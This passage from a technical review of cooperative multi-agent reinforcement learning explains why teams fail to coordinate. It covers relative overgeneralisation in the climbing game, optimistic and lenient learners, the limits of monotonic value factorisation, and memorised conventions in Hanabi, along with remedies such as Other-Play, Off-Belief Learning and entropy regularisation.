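In four of the six battles, AgentMixer won more often than two methods that have no information gap at execution, so closing the gap cannot be its only advantage. On SMACv2, agents that saw the full state did little better than agents with only local observations (see the section on benchmarks). Some of the improvement probably comes from letting the agents coordinate their exploration during training. The extra network slows training, which took about 1.7 times as long as MAPPO with five agents and 2.5 times as long with ten.

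### ACPO: training without a teacher

Matsunaga, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, object to teacher-student schemes because the teacher has to control the whole team in training, which becomes infeasible when there are very many joint actions or when communication takes too many resources. Their method, agent-chained policy optimisation, doesn't use a teacher.

ACPO treats a simultaneous decision as a chain. Agent 1 commits to a set of action probabilities, agent 2 chooses its own in the light of agent 1's, and so on. No agent sees the action that another actually takes. Each has its own value estimate Vᵢ, and the learning signal passes along the chain:

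ζᵢ = γ′Vᵢ₊₁ − Vᵢ for every agent but the last, and ζₙ = r + γ′V₁(next step) − Vₙ.

The signal ζᵢ measures how much agent i's choice changed the prospects of the agent after it. The last agent's signal also includes the reward r. The discount γ′ is the nth root of γ, so a full round of the chain discounts the future by γ.

Matsunaga and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a game in which two agents each pick A, B or C. They earn 5 if both pick A, 10 for B and 20 for C, and lose 20 if their picks differ. If both start with A, neither has a reason to switch alone, because their picks would then differ. In ACPO, agent 2 learns the best reply to each of agent 1's possible choices, including those agent 1 is not currently making. Agent 1 can then compare the payoffs of 5, 10 and 20, and switches to C. Agent 2 follows without a message because it holds a copy of agent 1's policy.

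Each agent trains a network to predict the earlier agents' action probabilities from its own history. Under partial observability, a copy of agent 1's policy would not be enough for agent 2, because agent 2 does not know agent 1's history. As derived above, the best prediction is again an average over what the agent cannot see. But here the average is a correct belief about a teammate, and the agent still learns its own actions from reward. In the passage example, B would correctly predict that A takes passage 1 and would learn from collisions whether to follow.

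The proof that ACPO reaches the best joint policy covers only fully observable problems small enough to store in a table. Matsunaga and colleagues leave a full extension to Dec-POMDPs for later work. In their experiments, ACPO beat MAPPO and the other baselines on every task in a simulated warehouse, with the widest margins for eight and twelve robots. On SMACv2, ACPO had the highest average return in three of five battles, and QMIX did in the other two. When the researchers kept the predictions as an extra input but removed the chained signal, performance fell to about MAPPO's level. The gain therefore comes from coordinating the agents' updates, and the experiments do not show how much the method helps with hidden information.

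### When plain distillation is enough

Plain distillation works if the student can reproduce the teacher's actions exactly from its own history. Warrington and colleagues call this identifiability, and prove that the student then gets as much reward as the teacher. The student needs only the parts of the state that the teacher's choice depends on. If all agents see those parts and the teacher never chooses at random, the teacher's policy can be split among the agents without losing any reward.

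Whether the condition holds depends on the teacher as well as the task. If the two passages were equally long, a teacher that always split the agents would do just as well as the original. Its students could copy it perfectly, while the original teacher's students would still collide in one episode in eight. Warrington and colleagues therefore call a task safe for plain distillation only if every optimal teacher is identifiable.

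Memory can also close the gap. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, studies tasks in which an episode gradually reveals what the teacher knew from the start, so a student that uses its whole history can copy the teacher better later on. This helps only if the student survives its early mistakes and can get the information without taking an action that the teacher would skip. The tiger game meets neither condition. Each agent in a team must also copy the teacher more accurately than an agent acting alone. If ten agents each match the teacher 99% of the time, independently, the team matches it only about 90% of the time.

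A developer can measure the divergence between student and teacher at the end of training. In Warrington and colleagues' grid tests, it stayed high for plain imitation and fell close to zero for A2D. But a low average doesn't rule out a rare, serious mistake. If A were big in only 1% of episodes, the divergence for student B would fall from 0.35 to 0.03, but the agents would still collide about once in every 200 episodes.

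## Third explanation: noise and exploring teammates mislead learning

Agents that learn from reward alone find good joint actions by trial and error, while their teammates do the same. When an attempt fails, an agent often knows only what it did and what reward the team received. Suppose the two warehouse robots lift the crate and it falls. The first robot can't tell whether its partner was trying a different grip or the floor was slippery. It should ignore a failure caused by its partner's experiment, because the experiments will stop when training ends, but it should learn from one caused by the floor, which will be just as slippery at execution.

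According to the third explanation, agents that draw the wrong conclusions during training settle on a poor joint policy before execution begins. This can happen even in a fully observable task.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced a small game that researchers still use to study the problem. Two agents choose A, B or C at the same moment, and the team receives the reward in the matching cell:

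| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents should choose A. But early in training, each agent's partner acts more or less at random. Actions A, B and C then give agent 1 average rewards of −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, and agent 2 average rewards of −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore learn to prefer C, and they receive 5 when both choose it.

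Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the agents then move from C to B. While agent 2 stays with C, agent 1 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B. Agent 2 then raises it to 7 by switching to B as well. They stop there because an agent that tries A alone earns −30. If agent 2 splits its other choices evenly between B and C, A becomes agent 1's best action only when agent 2 chooses A more than 61% of the time.

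This mistake is called relative overgeneralisation. The agent prefers an action that does tolerably with any partner action over one that is best only when the partner matches it. The game also has a shadowed equilibrium. An equilibrium is a joint action that no agent can improve by changing its own action alone. Another joint action shadows it if one agent's departure from the equilibrium can yield a lower payoff than any single agent's departure from the other. The pair of Cs shadows the pair of As because the payoff can fall to −30 when one agent leaves the As, but never falls below 0 when one agent leaves the Cs.

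More natural tasks have the same structure. *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson, 2019) describes two predators that have cornered their prey and must attack together, because it escapes from a lone attacker. If the penalty for an escape is larger than the reward for a catch, a predator whose partner attacks half the time loses on average by attacking, so neither learns to attack. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues argue that the tiger agents open an agreed door without listening because their partners' behaviour changes during training.

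### Why one remedy can make another problem worse

Matignon and co-authors classified the obstacles that agents face when each learns by itself. These include shadowed equilibria, randomness in rewards and transitions, and changes in teammates' behavior as they learn.

Teammates' exploration, which the literature calls the alter-exploration problem, is a fourth. If each of n agents tries a random action with probability ε, at least one of them does so with probability

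1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each agent independently explores with probability ε = 0.1, at least one agent explores on 19% of steps in a team of two and 65% in a team of ten. A large team may therefore rarely see what its current policies earn when everyone follows them.

The last obstacle is choosing among equally good joint actions. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two agents that earn a reward if both choose the first action or both choose the second. If the agents learn from different samples of past episodes, one may settle on the first action and the other on the second.

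Palmer and colleagues stress that a remedy for one of these obstacles often leaves agents more exposed to another. Optimism is the clearest case.

### Optimism works until rewards are noisy

In Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning (2000), each agent treats every disappointing reward as a teammate's fault. It raises its estimate for an action when the result is better than expected and otherwise leaves the estimate unchanged. It also keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate, which helps teammates stay on the same joint action when several are good. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates rise to 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, and agent 2's rise to 11, 7 and 6, so both choose A. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe the method as optimal for tasks without randomness.

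Now suppose that when both agents choose B, they receive 14 or 0 with equal chance. The average is still 7, but an optimistic agent ignores the zeros and values B at 14. It therefore chooses B over A, which lowers the average reward by 4 points.

Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that Matignon and co-authors proposed in 2007. It learns quickly from good surprises and slowly from bad ones. In a game with a single step, with δ = reward − Q as the surprise, the update is

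Q ← Q + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Q ← Q + βδ if δ < 0, where β < α.

If the partner always matches, the estimate for the noisy B settles where the upward and downward pushes balance, at α(14 − Q) = βQ. This gives

Q = 14 / (1 + β/α).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the estimate is 12.7, still above the 11 that A earns. It falls below 11 only if β/α is greater than 3/11, or about 0.27.

A ratio that high makes the agents too cautious while their partners are still exploring. The same balancing calculation for agent 1 gives these estimates:

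| β/α | A, random partner | C, random partner | Noisy B, matching partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore bad surprises) | 11.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 12.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 10.8 |
| 1 (ordinary averaging) | −6.3 | 1.7 | 7.0 |

Against a random partner, agent 1 prefers A to C only if the ratio is below 0.2, and agent 2 only if it is below 1/7. No fixed ratio meets these limits and also exceeds 3/11.

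The 3/11 threshold applies to agents that already match, so teams with a lower ratio don't always end up choosing B. At a ratio of 0.1, with a partner that still chooses at random, agent 1 values A at 6.7 and the noisy B at 6.1. Both agents would start out preferring A. But if they happen to match on B often enough, they come to expect 12.7 from it and have no reason to look for anything better.

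*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes relative overgeneralisation as too much caution about a partner's erratic behaviour. It groups the older methods with recent optimistic versions of PPO, the family of algorithms that includes MAPPO, and connects them to the theory of risk-seeking decisions. The noisy game shows the drawback of seeking risk, since a risk-seeking agent may prefer a gamble between 14 and 0 to a guaranteed 11.

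### Forgiving less over time

Lenient learning starts with a lot of optimism and gradually withdraws it. An agent ignores a bad surprise with probability

l = 1 − e^(−KT),

where K is a constant and T is a "temperature" that falls each time the agent meets the same observation and action. On average, this has the same effect as hysteretic learning with a ratio of e^(−KT). The ratio is 0.05 when KT is 3, and it rises to 1 as T approaches zero. A lenient agent can therefore overlook its partner's experiments at first and average over the noise later.

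The temperature schedule is hard to get right. If the temperature falls too slowly, the agents learn to choose B because of the lucky 14s. If it falls while an agent's partner is still experimenting, the agent learns to avoid A.

Exploration bonuses cause a related problem, since an agent may find a situation surprising only because of what a teammate did. Böhmer and colleagues had four agents hunt either a valley prey worth 5 or a harder-to-reach mountain prey worth 10. A bonus for unfamiliar situations sped up learning but kept the agents from finding the best policy. The researchers then gave the bonus only to a central controller, which ran half the training episodes and was discarded after training. The separate agents learned from its episodes. They learned even faster than when they received the bonus themselves, and their performance remained stable once they had found the mountain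 prey.

### Early tests with neural networks

These ideas came from small games in which a table can hold every estimate. The main tests on larger tasks date from 2017 and 2019. As comparisons of algorithms, those tests are now mostly of historical interest, but they separate the obstacles to coordination better than many later benchmarks do.

Omidshafiei and colleagues combined hysteretic learning with recurrent networks in Dec-HDRQN (decentralised hysteretic deep recurrent Q-network). Each agent trains on only its own local history, but the agents share a random seed so that they all learn from the same stored episodes at the same time. This makes them more likely to settle on the same joint action.

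In the test, agents pursued moving targets on a grid, and the team received a reward of 1 if its members caught their targets at exactly the same moment. Sightings of the targets disappeared at random, and one move in ten went astray. With two agents, two targets and 30% of sightings missing, ordinary learners became unstable on a 5 × 5 grid and learned nothing on 6 × 6 or 7 × 7 grids. Dec-HDRQN learned to coordinate on all three. Ordinary learners also failed on an 8 × 8 grid with a single target that was always visible, averaging 0.05 compared with 0.76 for Dec-HDRQN, so missing observations were not the whole cause.

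A failed attempt in this pursuit task earns no reward but isn't penalized. The test therefore shows that hysteresis protects agents from their partners' exploration, but it is only weak evidence about whether they will risk a penalty of −30. Ratios from 0.1 to 0.6 all worked, and 0.4 to 0.5 worked best.

Palmer and colleagues reintroduce the penalties in their Apprentice Firemen Game, where two agents each collect an explosive (A), a fire extinguisher (B) or a fire blanket (C) and then meet at a fire. Two explosives earn 0.8, an explosive and an extinguisher earn −1, two extinguishers earn 0.6 and two blankets earn 0.4. In the partly noisy version, two extinguishers earn 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest.

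Their method, negative update intervals, is meant to separate bad luck from mismatches by the size of the reward. For each item, an agent keeps an interval from the lowest to the highest reward it expects when its partner cooperates. The lower end starts at the highest reward seen so far and falls slowly, but only after episodes that went about as well as the best one. The agent discards episodes that earn less than the lower end, and a second check removes rewards far below the item's recent average. In the noisy climbing game, an agent with an interval from 0 to 14 for B would keep the zeros and discard the −30s, so its estimate for B would be about 7.

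This works only if the worst result of good cooperation is better than the penalty for a mismatch. It also requires matching each episode to an action. That was easy here because each agent carried one item, but many tasks have no such label.

Each setting had 30 training runs. With fixed rewards, agents with enough optimism mostly chose the explosives, while hysteretic agents with a ratio of 0.9 drifted to the blankets. With partly noisy rewards, agents with a ratio of 0.5 chose extinguishers more often. The balancing calculation above implies that these agents should value two extinguishers at 0.75 and explosives at 0.8, but this margin of 0.05 was evidently too small for networks that were still learning.

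Lenient agents coped when only some rewards were noisy, but struggled when every reward was noisy and they could not see each other while choosing. They also had limited success when ten wandering civilians blocked their way. Leniency has to decrease separately for each combination of observation and action. The game had about 16 million of these combinations, and the agents had not settled after 10,000 episodes. Agents with negative update intervals mostly found the explosives in all these conditions, although a few runs failed when all rewards were noisy.

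Agents often coordinated better when they could see their partner's choice of equipment, because they no longer had to guess it. Hysteretic agents with ratios of 0.7 and 0.9 found the best pair in many runs when they could watch each other collect equipment, but in only two runs when they could not. The wandering civilians made coordination harder because they caused the agents' estimates to swing so much that extinguishers often looked better than explosives for long periods.

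### What a monotonic team value cannot express

Centralised training should help, because the learning algorithm receives both agents' actions and can link the −30 to the mismatch that caused it. But methods such as VDN and QMIX have to represent this information through a separate value for each agent.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive the values that VDN's sum produces when agents explore independently. Each action receives its average result over everything the teammates did, minus a baseline that is the same for all of that agent's actions. If all nine joint actions of the climbing game occur equally often, the fitted team value is

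row average + column average − overall average.

For two As, this is −6.3 − 6.3 + 3.4 = −9.2, although the true reward is 11. For two Cs, it is 1.7 + 3.7 + 3.4 = 8.8, although the true reward is 5. Agents trained with VDN therefore make the same mistake as agents that learn alone.

QMIX's mixing network is more flexible, but a rise in one agent's value still can't lower the team value, so agent 1's actions must rank in the same order whatever agent 2 does. No monotonic mixture can therefore represent the climbing game, where agent 1's actions rank A, C, B from best to worst when agent 2 chooses A, but B, C, A when agent 2 chooses B.

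*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows the result on a similar game, where two agents earn 12 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX learned a value of −12 for both agents choosing A, and chose a pair of actions worth 0.

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixture but gives some errors less weight in training. A separate network, without the monotonic restriction, estimates the value of every joint action. Errors count in full for the agents' current choice and for any joint action with a higher estimated value. All other errors get a weight w below 1. The mixture can then estimate bad joint actions less accurately so that it estimates good ones more accurately.

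Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, test which joint actions such methods can settle on. They take a joint action as the current choice, set the weights accordingly and fit the values again. The joint action is a stable point if the agents still choose it. They show that in some games the best joint action is not stable under weighted QMIX, whatever the value of w.

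Suppose all joint actions in the climbing game occur equally often. Once the agents have found the pair of As, every other cell has weight w. The closest monotonic fit that still ranks A first for both agents has a squared error of about 1,460w, while one that ranks C first has an error of about 1,191w. Both errors are proportional to w, so the better fit leads the agents away from the best joint action however small w is.

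QPLEX removes the limit on representation by separating the value of a situation from the advantage of each joint action and applying the monotonic restriction only to the advantages. It can therefore express any team value that satisfies IGM. Wang and colleagues prove that learning with this full class reaches the best joint policy if every update finds the fit with the smallest error. Tao and colleagues examine other starting points and find that QPLEX has several stable points that are not optimal, so a method that can represent the best joint policy may still settle on a worse one.

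### The problem in recent experiments

Tao and colleagues address this by having the agents choose in several rounds. After each round, the algorithm subtracts the value of the chosen joint action from the values of all the others and replaces negative results with zero. If the agents in the climbing game first choose two Cs, worth 5, the remaining values are 6 for two As, 2 for two Bs, 1 for B with C, and 0 everywhere else, including where the −30s were. Under idealised assumptions, the next choice must be one of the three improvements, and repeating the process eventually leads both agents to A.

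They tested the method on random games in which only a few joint actions have a positive reward and a single agent's deviation causes a large loss. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions had a positive reward. QMIX found roughly the smallest of these rewards, weighted QMIX found a middling one, and the new method always found the largest. The new method still did best with five agents and eight actions each, but the 8 good joint actions among 32,768 were often too rare to find.

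Tao and colleagues tested eight agents in a pursuit task where catching a prey takes at least two agents, and set the penalty for trying alone at 0, 2 or 5. Every method did well with no penalty. As the penalty grew, agents trained with the older methods learned not to attack at all and earned about 0. Weighted QMIX worked only up to moderate penalties, and the multi-round method did best even at 5.

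The multi-round method, as described, would require a real team to exchange information at execution, which is a drawback for agents that must act separately. In each round, an agent needs to know what the whole team chose in the previous round, and the decision to stop uses a joint value computed from every agent's history.

Hu and colleagues argue that the monotonic restriction is unnecessary, and their version of QMIX allows negative mixing weights. They object that earlier analyses assume uniformly random exploration, whereas agents in practice mostly take the action with the highest estimated value. They claim to prove that, with nearly greedy exploration, learning moves away from any accurate fit in which the agents' individually best actions do not form the best joint action.

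The proof covers a game with one state and fixed rewards, so it doesn't cover noise. One step also assumes that whenever the current joint choice is not the best, some agent can improve it by changing its action alone. This is false in the climbing game, where the agents earn 7 if both choose B and less if either one switches alone. It is also false in Hu and colleagues' game with a reward of 12, because switching to A from a pair worth 0 gives −12. Their method still learned the correct values in that game and chose the pair worth 12, so the experiment supports the method better than the proof does.

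The unrestricted method also did better than QMIX and QPLEX on three StarCraft battles and three football tasks. Those tests added a curiosity bonus and a different learning target, so they don't show how much removing the restriction helped. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, consider monotonic methods well suited to StarCraft, because one unit's action at a single step rarely matters much. In their StarCraft tests, the multi-round method was among the best in six scenarios, QMIX in three, and weighted QMIX and QPLEX in one each.

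Relative overgeneralisation remains a problem. *QSIM* (2026), a paper on overestimated values, uses a relabelled climbing game as a test and describes many algorithms as failing to hold the best joint action or getting stuck at a safer one. *Certifying cooperation* (September 2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever the task allows one. It therefore proposes a generator that checks whether each task requires cooperation.

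The third explanation accounts well for teams that never learn to take a risk together, but less well for a sudden drop in reward at execution. Two agents that settle on B in the climbing game earn 7 both in the simulator and afterwards, so a developer who knows that 11 is possible can spot the failure during training. By contrast, agents that have memorised a convention may get the full reward in training and fail only when they meet a new partner.

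## Fourth explanation: agents memorise conventions

Agents that train only with each other can often earn the full reward by following a convention, an arbitrary agreement about who does what and when, while ignoring what happens around them. Under a grounded policy, an agent's actions depend on what it has observed. The fourth explanation is that training often produces conventions where the developer expected grounded policies, and that the agents then lose coordination after a disturbance.

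Suppose the two warehouse robots have learned to carry their crate along a fixed route in 50 timed moves. At each move, each robot has a 1% chance of slipping, which puts it one move behind, and neither can notice a slip or catch up. The chance that neither slips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average they are in step for about 34 of the 50 moves, including moves where a slip by one robot has cancelled out an earlier slip by the other. If they could see a slip and correct it by the next move, they would be out of step for about one of the 50 moves.

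These slips are transition noise. Observation noise would not affect the robots, because their script is an open-loop policy. The example assumes the robots never slipped in the simulator. If they had, the script would have scored badly there too, and they would have had a reason to learn to watch each other. A memorised script can therefore explain a sudden drop in performance at execution only if something has changed since training, such as the amount of noise or the partner.

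### The Prediction Game

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) introduces a game that should be impossible to play well without paying attention to the other agents. Each of four agents sees only what its two neighbours did at the previous step, then picks an action and guesses what the other three are picking at the same moment. The team's reward is the accuracy of these guesses.

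The agents learned with independent PPO, each using its own network. Some networks were recurrent and others had no memory. The researchers also trained blind agents, which received no observations, not even a record of their own past actions. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed a fixed cycle, repeating one action for a few steps before switching to the next.

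| Agents | All four trained together | Two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, sighted | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, sighted | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can do this well because if every agent always picks the same action, the others can learn to guess it without looking. The sighted agents seem to have found a similar solution. Tessera and colleagues measured the mutual information between observations and actions, which is zero when an agent's observations don't help predict its actions. Even for sighted agents, it was low compared with the possible maximum of 8. The mutual information between their memory and their actions was also low.

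The new partners often repeated themselves, so an agent that guessed "the same as last time" for its neighbours would often have been right. Yet sighted agents did no better with them than blind agents did, allowing for the uncertainty in the scores. The size of the fall is consistent with each of the two remaining learners still guessing the other correctly and having a one-in-four chance with either newcomer. If only these two learners' guesses count, (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3, or half, would be correct on average.

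The researchers next trained new agents alongside two such partners from the start. Each partner began every episode at a random point in its cycle, so the learners could only tell which point it had reached by watching it. Recurrent agents learned to predict the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The mutual information rose for both observations and memory. So the type of network that had ignored its observations in the first experiment could use them when the task required it.

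The game has no observation or transition noise, so the fall from 9.97 to 4.80 is entirely due to the new partners and is not evidence that noise would have disrupted the original four. The only randomness in the environment is the partners' starting point, a form of initial-state noise, which helped by making a fixed script useless while the agents were still learning. The experiments cover only independent PPO, and Tessera and colleagues leave methods with central critics for later work.

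### Private codes in Hanabi

Most research on conventions uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. The players try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. If the team misplays three cards, it scores 0.

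A hint that a card is green carries grounded information, because the card is green no matter who gives the hint or why. If the players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this". Agents trained together can invent codes that are harder to guess. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left.

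Researchers expose such codes through cross-play, which tests agents with partners from a different training run. If one run produces the policies π₁ and π₂, and another produces π₁′ and π₂′, the cross-play score is

½ [ J(π₁, π₂′) + J(π₁′, π₂) ],

where J is the average reward of a pair. Self-play pairs the agents that trained together, and a large gap between the two scores suggests that each run has its own conventions.

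Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with the simplified action decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, and the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

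### Other-Play: randomising the labels

A game with ten levers illustrates the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed. Two strangers each pull one lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together always settle on a lever that pays 1. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so separate training runs settle on different ones, and agents from different runs average only about 0.11 (1/9) when paired. They would earn 0.9 if they all chose the tenth lever, the only one with a distinct reward.

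Other-Play makes agents face this problem during training. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 possible rearrangements of the five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts them. Training then goes as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the software draws a random relabelling for each agent separately.
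2. Each agent sees the game and acts in its own labels, and the software translates. One agent's blue may be the other's red.
3. The agents learn from the shared reward as usual.

The objective changes from J(π₁, π₂) to the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. Agents that prefer one particular lever with a reward of 1 now get an average of 0.11 even in training, while agents that choose the 0.9 lever still get 0.9. In Hanabi, the convention "blue means play the first card" stops working because the partner may see a different colour.

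Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents on the auxiliary task of predicting whether their cards are playable raised it to 17.65 on its own, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 throughout. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Unlike the earlier scores, these averages count the points a team scored before losing its last life.

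The relabelling does not remove every arbitrary code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called. Other-Play also requires developers to know the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns them instead, and reports that agents trained with 11 learned symmetries coordinate well in cross-play.

### Off-Belief Learning: reading actions as if they meant nothing

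In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), the same group removes the codes without a list of symmetries. The paper illustrates the idea with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can leave a light on or off as a signal, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, for a reward of −5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess the pet, for +10 if right and −10 if wrong, or decline to guess, for 0.5.

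Agents trained together learn to signal with the light and earn 10. But "on" means cat in about half the runs and dog in the others, so pairs from different runs average about 0. If Alice removes the barrier instead, she and any partner who reports what he sees earn 5.

Off-Belief Learning starts from a fixed baseline policy π₀, which can simply pick actions at random, and trains a new policy π₁. At each decision, an agent takes three steps:

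1. It works out how likely each hidden situation is, on the assumption that everyone's past actions came from π₀.
2. It estimates the reward for each possible action, on the assumption that everyone follows π₁ from now on.
3. It favours the action with the highest estimate.

In symbols, the estimate is

Q(a | hᵢ) = E[ reward for a + future reward under π₁ | hᵢ, past actions from π₀ ].

A random Alice would switch on the light equally often for either pet, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing is worth 0 on average, so he does better by declining to guess, which earns 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet and guesses correctly. Alice expects 0.5 from signalling, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it.

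The separation between past and future matters because, if Alice assumed that Bob would also act at random in the future, she would value removing the barrier at −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8, and would end the game. The older method of training a best response to a random partner relies on this mistaken assumption.

In Hanabi, the training software uses a network that predicts an agent's cards from that agent's history, as if the partner's past moves had been random. The software samples a hand from this network, simulates the agent's next action and the partner's reply, and trains the agent on the result. Agents trained this way treated each hint only as the facts it revealed, and scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play.

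Developers can repeat the procedure with the finished policy as the new baseline. At the second level, an agent assumes that its partner's past hints were useful, so it can infer more from them. The agents develop conventions again, but each level builds them from the one below, and separate runs should reach the same ones. At the fourth level, the agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. Paired with an agent trained to imitate human players, they averaged 16.76, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play.

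Hu and colleagues prove that Off-Belief Learning produces a unique policy from a given baseline, but only if the agents take turns. If two agents have to press the same one of two buttons at the same moment, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is no different from self-play and may settle on either button. The designers can make the agents act in order during training, but the order may change the policy. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that language models also invent incompatible light signals for the cat and the dog. They point out that another limit of Off-Belief Learning is that it discards any convention that partners establish during play.

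### A simpler method has overtaken both

By late 2025, ordinary independent PPO had beaten the specialised methods at Hanabi with one setting changed. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a small incentive to keep action probabilities spread out. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. After training, each agent always took its most probable action.

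| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD (2020) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play and the auxiliary task (2020) | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 (2021) | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 (2021) | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Independent PPO, bonus weight 0.01 (2025) | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Independent PPO, bonus weight 0.05 (2025) | 24.48 | 24.45 |

In the 2020 rows, the paired agents have different network designs, which makes cross-play harder, so small differences between the older and newer scores mean little. Within the 2025 experiments, the bonus raised the four-player cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10. Forkel and colleagues also trained their own version of Off-Belief Learning up to level 6 for two players, and it reached 24.30.

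They explain the effect with a small game. Two agents earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, and lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B. Any pair that includes C earns 1. Agents trained together settle on A or on B, so pairs from different runs average 0. If the bonus keeps a partner choosing A and B with probability p each, and C otherwise, then choosing either A or B earns an average of 2p − 2p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − 2p. This is less than the 1 from choosing C, so every run comes to prefer C.

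Forkel and colleagues prove that, when the bonus has enough weight, learning always arrives at the same policy, wherever it starts. The proof assumes exact gradients and policies small enough to store in a table, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy is good. If removing the barrier lowers the score by 8 instead of 5, Alice should still remove it, because the total would be 2, compared with 1 for ending the game. But if Bob always guesses, removing it is better only if he is right more than 95% of the time, and the bonus keeps his accuracy below that during training. Alice therefore learns to end the game. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn.

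All these comparisons use cross-play between runs of the same software to estimate how well agents would coordinate with strangers. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether this is a good test by training Other-Play agents in Yokai with 11 competent variants of the software. Pairs from different variants averaged 4.85 and pairs from the same variant 4.89, so changing the software made no meaningful difference. This supports the usual test, but only for one game and one method.

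The self-play agent in the board game club's trial averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, but 9.15 with humans. Researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict coordination with humans, according to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026).

### Training with varied teammates

Training an agent with many different partners can stop it relying on one partner's habits, but this depends on which partners they are. In the lever game, a population of self-play partners would include agents that choose each of the nine levers with a reward of 1, but none that choose the lever with a reward of 0.9. A newcomer trained with them would average 0.11 from any of the nine and nothing from the 0.9 lever, so it would never learn that the 0.9 lever is the best choice with a stranger. The Other-Play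 paper reports that training a population in Hanabi did not produce high cross-play scores. More recently, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) compares ways of training a main agent and its partners together.

The approach is better suited to teams that will meet partners with fixed habits. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues) describes a warehouse where lifting a box takes three robots, some from company A and some from company B. Company A trains its own robots but does not control the others, and the mix changes from one job to the next.

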